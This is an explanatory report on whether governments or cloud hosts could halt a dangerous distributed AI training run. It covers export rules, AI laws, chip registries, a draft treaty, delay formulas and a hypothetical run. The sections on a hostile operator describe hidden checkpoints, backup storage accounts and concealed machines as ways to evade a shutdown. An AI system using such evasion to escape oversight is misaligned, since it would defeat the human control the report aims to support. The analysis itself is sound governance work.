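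The United States has considered giving itself more direct powers over hosts. In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report on those who trained large AI models. According to the law firm WSGR, the department could have blocked a customer's use of cloud services if it believed the customer might use them for malicious cyber activity. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* adds that the rules would have applied, through American companies, to their resellers around the world.

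The proposal doesn't seem to have become law. The consultation closed on April 29, 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that a 2023 executive order imposed identity checks on cloud companies, but the checks depended on this unfinished rule, and the order ended in January 2025.

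More recent American rules regulate hosts through the chips they buy. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, companies can export certain chips to China only if the recipient screens its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A broader rule followed on November 19, 2026. Until then, the government had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data center outside China could therefore rent Chinese companies access to chips they couldn't have imported without a license. The November rule is meant to close this gap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

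Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the new rule works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. With 8-bit values, an H100 scores about 1,980 × 8 = 15,840, so the threshold is equivalent to:

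12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 H100 chips

The total can include chips in several "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network and function as one. Seferis and Fist would add up the parts of a split job in a similar way, but this rule requires a license only if the customer is from one of the listed countries. In any case, the rule would not have covered a run as small as Covenant-72B, whose roughly 135 working chips together score about 4.9 million. Data centers that already serve customers from the listed countries have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The details may change, because the bureau is accepting comments until January 19.

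The main AI laws place their duties on developers. The EU's AI Act regulates "providers", but it uses the word differently from this report. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains that a provider under the Act is someone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The Act also regulates "deployers", who use AI systems. A company that only rents out chips is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what developers of general-purpose models have had to supply since August 2025, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and notes further duties above 10^25 FLOP.

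Rahman writes that California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must report safety incidents and may not make false statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers, the law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

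None of these laws seems to require a host to isolate a dangerous run. The 2024 proposal's power to block customers would have come closest. Without that power, a government would probably need a court order, general emergency powers or the host's voluntary help, separately in each country.

### Finding machines without relying on one host

Rahman concludes that a determined and well-funded developer could use distributed training to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold without using any site large enough to trigger monitoring. The paper then rates six possible countermeasures, on the assumption that governments actually put them in place:

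| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
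| Monitoring by internet companies | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, not measurements. Speed limits are rated "high", but Rahman considers them infeasible in practice because they would have to slow ordinary home connections far below current speeds.

**Chip registries.** Owners would have to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap AI chips. This is particularly useful against distributed training, which needs more chips than the same run would in one building. A registry could also check where the chips are. A server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay before the reply sets a limit on the distance:

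distance ≤ 300 kilometers per millisecond × delay ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further. Rahman notes that if many chips stopped answering, this would itself alert the authorities.

Under a related proposal, offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a license that an authority renews from time to time. In an emergency, the authority could refuse to renew the licenses, and the chips would stop when their current licenses ran out, without any action by the host. But current chips lack both location verification and offline licensing, and manufacturers can't add these features later unless a chip already has suitable firmware (its built-in software). Many of the chips now in use would remain outside the system for the rest of their working lives.

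**Whistleblower rewards.** Rahman proposes a program to reward and protect people who report unauthorized training runs. It is modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. A bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for illegal chip exports, and the Senate had passed it by the time Rahman's paper appeared in May 2026. Rahman's program could start immediately because it needs no new hardware, but one country's rewards and protections would do little for an insider at a foreign government's secret project. Governments also couldn't count on a tip in an emergency, because someone has to decide to come forward.

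Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network instead of going from one site to the next, because a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo can survive the loss of individual sites. Inspectors would arrive at short notice, as Americans and Russians did at each other's nuclear facilities under a treaty that took effect in 2011. For INTELLECT-1, coordinated inspections would have meant visiting up to eight data centers in five countries at about the same time, with permission to enter each one.

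Coordination would be easier if hosts had already combined their records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that cloud companies report each customer's total computing to the American government or accredited auditors, and share information with one another, as Seferis and Fist also propose. The reports would come only twice a year, which is too slow to help in an emergency, but the records might show in advance which hosts had customers in common.

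### A treaty with inspectors in the data centers

The most ambitious plan for joint action is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with anything like current methods. Rahman also works at MIRI and thanks Scher for extensive feedback, so Rahman's ranking is not an independent endorsement of the treaty's methods.

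A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring. INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B all fall in the range that needs approval. The Marin run, at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal, as would any frontier run.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A server with eight B200s, like those Covenant-72B's participants used, is equivalent to about 18 H100s and would just exceed the limit. Rahman thinks the limit is too loose and would also count the chips' memory.

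To find existing chips, the coalition would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, because no existing technology can reliably verify remotely what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues designed these measures to prevent dangerous training, but they would also help in an emergency, because the coalition would know where most large clusters were and would already have people on site who could see whether the machines had stopped.

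The plan depends on wide participation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft relies on export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join, and on stronger measures to disrupt their AI development if those fail.

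The draft also restricts research, for a reason that affects every compute threshold. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the abilities that now take 10^24 FLOP would need only:

10^24 ÷ 3^5 ≈ 4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is below the level at which the treaty would require monitoring. The coalition would therefore ban research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues admit this is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

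### Cost, privacy and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. Its upper limit on training compute is already below what models such as DeepSeek-R1 used, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses, but acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to accept them. Registries and whistleblower programs would require far smaller sacrifices, and the case for them doesn't depend on such a high estimate of the danger.

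Identity checks and monitoring raise privacy problems. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, judged identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with other rules, such as privacy law. It also expresses doubt that wide monitoring of customers' activity would be legal or commercially workable. The Commerce Department argued in 2024 that many cloud companies already collect the necessary information, but Gilbert + Tobin says this may be a "pious hope".

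A chip registry is less intrusive because it records hardware, not customers' work. Inspectors inside data centers are a greater threat to trade secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the treaty's risks. They also reject monitoring home computers as morally undesirable, so a volunteer with one or two graphics cards, like some of those in Pluralis-8B, would remain outside the system.

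A body that can locate AI chips worldwide and decide who may use them could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the central facilities, the monitoring and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the current path is worse, since it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, since anyone else would see little benefit in return for the new government powers.

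The draft treaty gives the United States and China the first seats on its governing council, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. This offers them some protection from each other. Other countries would have less protection, because Scher and colleagues want any change to require the agreement of only a small number of governments.

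## What removing one provider would achieve

No joint system exists for stopping a dangerous training run, so the first to act in an emergency might be a single cloud company or a government with authority over only a few hosts. The effect of isolating their machines depends mainly on what those machines were doing and how quickly the operator can replace them, which often matter more than the machines' share of the run's chips.

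### How the runs compare

| Run | Who held full copies | Shared services | Lost machines replaced? | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Every node | Key-value store, VPN | Slowly, as sponsors added nodes every few days | Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-2 | Trainer, relay servers, every generating machine | Trainer, orchestrator, registration service, relays | Generators yes, trainer no | Prime Intellect |
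| Covenant-72B | Every participant | Cloudflare storage, leading validator, Bittensor blockchain | Usually by the next round | Covenant AI, though participants could refuse |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis only | First and last stages, admission server, averaging machines, checkpoint storage | Yes, from a queue | Pluralis |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tests | Every learner, and the syncer | Syncer, Pathways | Yes, when chips came back or spare ones joined | Google |
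| Core Automation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Core Automation |

In every case, one organization could have ended the run by giving an instruction. Whether providers can isolate a run matters when that organization refuses to stop it, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems.

Losing one ordinary machine would not have ended any of the first five runs. Such a loss can matter little when other machines are waiting to join, as they were for Pluralis-8B. Avraham and colleagues report that the run reached its limit of 60 outside machines within two days of admitting the first. Although machines kept leaving, about 60 were connected throughout the last five weeks. Successful applicants had typically been trying for 5.8 hours, though about a fifth got in on their first request.

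### The simplest case: a slower run

Suppose a run has T days left and a provider isolates machines that supply a fraction f of its computing speed. The rest of the run now works at 1 − f of its former speed, so if nothing replaces the lost machines:

new remaining time = T ÷ (1 − f)

If a training run has 100 days left, losing 5% of its speed adds only about five days. Losing 20% extends the remaining time to 125 days, losing half extends it to 200, and losing 90% extends it to 1,000. Removing a provider late in the run also has little effect. With ten days left, losing 20% of the speed adds two and a half days, and the model has already learned most of what it was going to learn.

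If the operator replaces the machines after d days, the run has lost a fraction f of its work for d days and then returns to full speed:

delay = f × d

Losing 20% of the compute for five days therefore delays the run by one day. If replacements are ready immediately, there is almost no delay. A provider can cause a long delay only if the operator has trouble finding spare machines or if other providers isolate the replacements too.

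Both formulas assume that speed is proportional to the number of machines. Google's experiments with borrowed chips support this assumption for its own method. Extra learners were available for half of each run's computing, so doubling the learners should have cut the total time to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2 = 75% of normal, and quadrupling them to 62.5%. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports 75% and 62%, which are so close to the predictions that the team may have calculated the times instead of measuring them. But with ordinary data parallelism, doubling the machines made training 2% slower, because copying the model to the new machines and exchanging gradients over slow links took more time than the extra machines saved.

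Lidin and colleagues extended the Covenant-72B training schedule by 450 rounds when participation fell. At about 21 minutes per round, this added nearly seven days, or about 8%, to the run. By the formula, cutting the run's speed by about 7% from the start would have caused the same delay.

A slower run doesn't necessarily cost more. Renting 80 servers for 125 days costs the same as renting 100 servers for 100 days. The extra cost of an interruption comes from idle chips, repeated work, and replacements rented in a hurry.

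The operator could also keep the original end date and accept less training. If a run lost 20% of its machines halfway through, it would finish on time with 10% less total compute. According to Google's scaling law for DiLoCo, that would raise the model's loss by only about 0.5%, so removing the provider would do very little to limit what the model can do.

### Where the formula fails

The formula treats all machines as interchangeable, which is reasonable when each one holds a full replica. In a pipeline, however, a host might hold every copy of one stage. Removing Pluralis-8B's first stage would have stopped training, but the formula predicts only that the rest of the run would have taken 11% longer, because that stage supplied about 10% of the run's computing power.

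Losing part of a stage can also do more damage than the formula suggests. Suppose a pipeline has seven equal stages with no spare capacity, and one host has half the machines in one stage. Losing that host would remove only 7% of the machines but halve the speed of the whole pipeline, which can go no faster than its slowest stage. Something similar happened in Pluralis-8B around step 38,000, when one middle stage lost a lot of its computing power and the whole run slowed down.

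Spare capacity makes a run less vulnerable to losing a provider. Pluralis deliberately kept more machines in the middle stages than it needed, and their graphics cards were busy less than half the time. The last stage, whose cards were busy about 80% of the time, limited the run's speed. A provider that removed a few middle-stage machines might therefore not have slowed the run. The admission server also assigned new machines to whichever stage was short of them, so even a serious imbalance might not have lasted.

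The formula also fails when too few machines remain for averaging to work. Synchronous data parallelism stalls if one replica is missing, unless the software leaves it out. Other systems need a minimum number of participants, called a quorum. Google used a quorum of one in most of its experiments, but with a quorum of six out of eight learners, isolating three would have stopped the shared model from advancing until somebody changed the setting. In Pluralis's tests, problems began when participation in averaging fell below about 85%.

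Such disruptions may be brief. In a separate test of the communication system, Avraham and colleagues abruptly shut down four of the machines that did the averaging for one stage. This left some averages incomplete, but later rounds went normally.

A company that hosts a shared service may supply none of a run's computing speed, in which case the formula predicts no delay if that company is removed. Cloudflare provided none of Covenant-72B's chips and Tailscale none of INTELLECT-1's, yet either could probably have interrupted the run. The length of the interruption would have depended on how quickly the operator could rebuild the service. Pluralis might have rebuilt quickly, because the scripts that set up its servers, databases and admission system can work with several cloud companies. It would still have needed a copy of the admission records, or some way to recreate them.

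### One hypothetical run, three actions

The following example puts numbers on these differences. I​magine a run that resembles Covenant-72B but is somewhat larger, with an operator that refuses to stop. The assumptions are:

- The run uses 40 equal servers at 12 hosts, and every server holds the full model. Five of the hosts have 16 of the servers between them.
- The servers exchange updates every 30 minutes through one storage company. The software leaves out any server that fails to report.
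- The run needs 100 days in all and has 40 left when the responder acts.
- The operator saves a checkpoint with the storage company every day and keeps another copy somewhere the responder doesn't know about.
- A waiting server needs seven hours to join. Finding 16 new servers takes five days, and moving to another storage company takes two.

Removing an ordinary participant takes away one server, which supplies 2.5% of the run's speed. Without a replacement, the remaining 40 days become 41. If another server is waiting, the delay is 2.5% of seven hours, or about ten minutes. The run also loses up to half an hour of the removed server's unshared work, equal to at most 45 seconds of the whole run's progress.

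If the host cut only the outside connection, the server could keep training alone, like one of Google's learners, provided it had downloaded its training text in advance, as Covenant-72B's participants did. But a single server would need 1,600 days to finish the hypothetical run.

**Removing the shared storage.** All 40 servers keep working but can't combine their results, so the shared model stops improving within half an hour. The operator needs two days to move, and the run finishes two days late. At the $50 an hour that Covenant-72B's servers cost, the idle servers would add:

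40 servers × 48 hours × $50 = $96,000

The storage company also held the daily checkpoints, but losing them does no immediate harm because every server has the current model in memory. The delay might be less than an hour if the operator had set up a second storage account in advance. If the responder could persuade each new storage company to close the operator's account too, each move would delay the run by another two days.

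**Removing several hosts at once.** The five hosts isolate their 16 servers, which supply 40% of the run's speed. Without replacements, the remaining 40 days of training take 67. If the operator replaces the servers after five days, the delay is 0.4 × 5 = 2 days. If the sudden loss made training unstable, as happened to INTELLECT-1, the operator might also have to go back to the previous day's checkpoint. Repeating a day's work with the remaining 24 servers would take another 1.7 days.

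| Action | Delay if nothing is replaced | Delay with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 1 day | About 10 minutes |
| Shared storage | No end to the interruption | 2 days |
| Five hosts with 16 servers | 27 days | 2 days |

Removing the storage and the five hosts together would delay the run by about three days if the operator replaced each as quickly as before. The run would make no progress for the first two days, then continue on the remaining 24 servers at 60% of its original speed for the next three.

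The hidden checkpoint makes almost no difference in any of these cases, because at least 24 servers still hold the model. But if the responder isolates all 40 servers and the storage, the hidden checkpoint limits the operator's loss to at most a day of training instead of 60 days, although the operator still has to find new servers.

### Evidence, a copy of the model and leads

Even if isolating a machine barely slows the run, the host can then help investigators examine that machine. A machine from INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B or Google's runs would contain the whole model, so investigators could test what the model can do, and the results could help them persuade other hosts or governments to act. An ordinary outside machine in Pluralis-8B would contain only four layers, which would be much less useful.

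A host that wanted the model fragment and the list of participants from a Pluralis-8B worker would have had to copy both before isolating the machine. The latest parameters are in memory, so they are lost when the power goes off, and cutting the network first can destroy them too. Avraham and colleagues designed each worker to shut itself down immediately if it lost contact with the other machines. Its list of participants would also have gone out of date quickly, because each machine renewed its entry every 30 seconds, and an entry expired and left no trace once its machine stopped renewing it.

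Only Pluralis's monitoring service kept a lasting record of which machines had been in the run and when. A responder could therefore have learned more about past participants from the operator than from any of the hosts. A responder could also have learned more about other participants from a single machine in INTELLECT-1, whose nodes contacted one another directly, than from one in Covenant-72B.

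Engineers can use the syncer's log in Google's system to repeat the training and get exactly the same parameters. If a model began to behave dangerously, investigators with the log, the training text and an earlier checkpoint could in principle recreate the model at any step after that checkpoint and find out when the behavior appeared.

A seized copy also needs protection, because the model could leak from it. The added risk would be small for some runs. Jaghouar and colleagues report that Prime Intellect published INTELLECT-1's intermediate checkpoints, training data and software, so anyone with enough chips could study the model or continue training it. Isolating one of the run's nodes would have revealed few secrets to investigators and deprived the operator of nothing important.

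### Warning the operator and cutting off bystanders

An operator can notice a missing machine quickly. INTELLECT-1's software dropped a node after six seconds without contact, and Pluralis's monitoring could alert staff when a stage ran short of machines. A hostile operator might respond by copying checkpoints to new places, opening accounts with other storage companies or hiding the remaining machines, as some Chinese Bitcoin miners seem to have done with foreign proxies.

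However, machines disappear for many ordinary reasons. Outside machines left Pluralis-8B about 15 times a day on average, so one more departure would have gone unnoticed. Even when a large group left at once, Avraham and colleagues could only guess why. An isolation would have been much easier to notice in INTELLECT-1, which never had more than 14 nodes.

A responder could instead leave a known machine running while looking for the others. This avoids warning the operator, but training continues. In the hypothetical run, watching for ten days would let the operator finish a quarter of the remaining work. Waiting makes sense only if it is likely to reveal a shared service or most of the hosts, and if the model isn't already doing harm. If the operator is cooperative, calling the company is probably the fastest way to stop the whole run.

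Harm to other customers depends on what the provider cuts off. Participants in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B used whole servers, so isolating the right one would have affected only the customer who rented it. A storage company could close a few accounts without affecting anyone else, but shutting down the whole service to be certain would disrupt every customer. Cutting off a Pluralis-8B machine in someone's home would disconnect the household. Even a correctly identified customer might be a volunteer who joined a lawful project and did not know anything was wrong.

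The provider might also pick the wrong server. Suppose it is only 50% sure that a server belongs to the hypothetical run. Isolating that server would give an expected delay of half a day at best, with an even chance of cutting off an innocent customer. This is hard to justify if delay is the only aim, but easier to justify if the server might hold a full copy of a model that investigators urgently need to test. A provider could reasonably act on weaker evidence for the storage accounts, because a correct decision there would stop all 40 servers.

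### Would such runs remain stoppable?

The comparison table supports the view that these runs can still be stopped because they rely on shared services. Open runs need such services partly because the operator can't trust the participants. Avraham and colleagues wanted a network with no leader during training, but they couldn't accept every machine that tried to join. Their admission server checked that each machine was powerful enough, could be reached by its peers and was running unmodified software. Without those checks or a replacement for them, a few bad participants could ruin the model.

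Doing more of the coordination between peers also adds overhead. Pluralis-8B stored its directories on the participating machines instead of a central server. When outsiders joined, the number of machines doubled, but the system completed about 20% fewer directory lookups per minute and 60% fewer updates. Each operation took roughly nine or ten times as long at first. The run tolerated this slowdown, which is evidence that decentralization is possible despite the overhead.

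Kryś and colleagues expect these obstacles to weaken. In the full peer-to-peer design they describe, participants would prove their work cryptographically and check one another's proofs, so there would be no admission server for a government to target. They compare this design to a blockchain such as Ethereum. They also estimate that startups working on decentralized training had raised around $145 million by mid-2025.

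Developers are already removing some of the weak points. When Prime Intellect reported the INTELLECT-1 run, it was writing software to replace the run's VPN. Pluralis found that its compression method roughly halved the size of the first stage in a 1-billion-parameter model, making it about as small as a middle stage. Outsiders could therefore hold copies of the first stage in a future run. If they did, isolating Pluralis's own machines would no longer remove that stage from the run.

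If every machine in a fully peer-to-peer run held a complete replica, providers could do little more than slow the run by the amount the delay formula gives. To slow it tenfold, they would have to isolate 90% of the computing speed and keep replacements out. A peer-to-peer pipeline would be more vulnerable, because providers could stop it by isolating every copy of one stage.

Some people see the difficulty of stopping such a run as part of its appeal. Import AI (2025) calls distributed training one of the most significant "political technologies" in AI research because it reduces the chance that a few owners of huge data centers will control the most advanced models. Kryś and colleagues list protection against concentrated power as a benefit too. Spreading control over a network in this way also prevents any single company from switching it off.

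The two views partly concern different periods. Every documented run so far has had a weak point, while Kryś and colleagues are warning about future networks. But removing a weak point may only pause a run. If the operator of the hypothetical run can move its storage in two days, the responder has two days to find the operator, reach the other hosts or obtain a court order. Whether future runs have weak points depends largely on whether strangers can check one another's work efficiently and reliably without a trusted third party. Covenant-72B, the most open of the large runs, still needed a validator to choose which contributions to use.

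Kryś and colleagues give reasons that hosts may still matter. Training with less communication still takes as many chips, and the companies with the most chips will probably keep building the most advanced models. Running even an openly released model on a large scale takes specialized hardware, usually in large clusters that a government can find. They warn that peer-to-peer networks might eventually also run finished models, which would weaken that form of control. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if its models stay far behind the leading ones and society develops adequate defenses.
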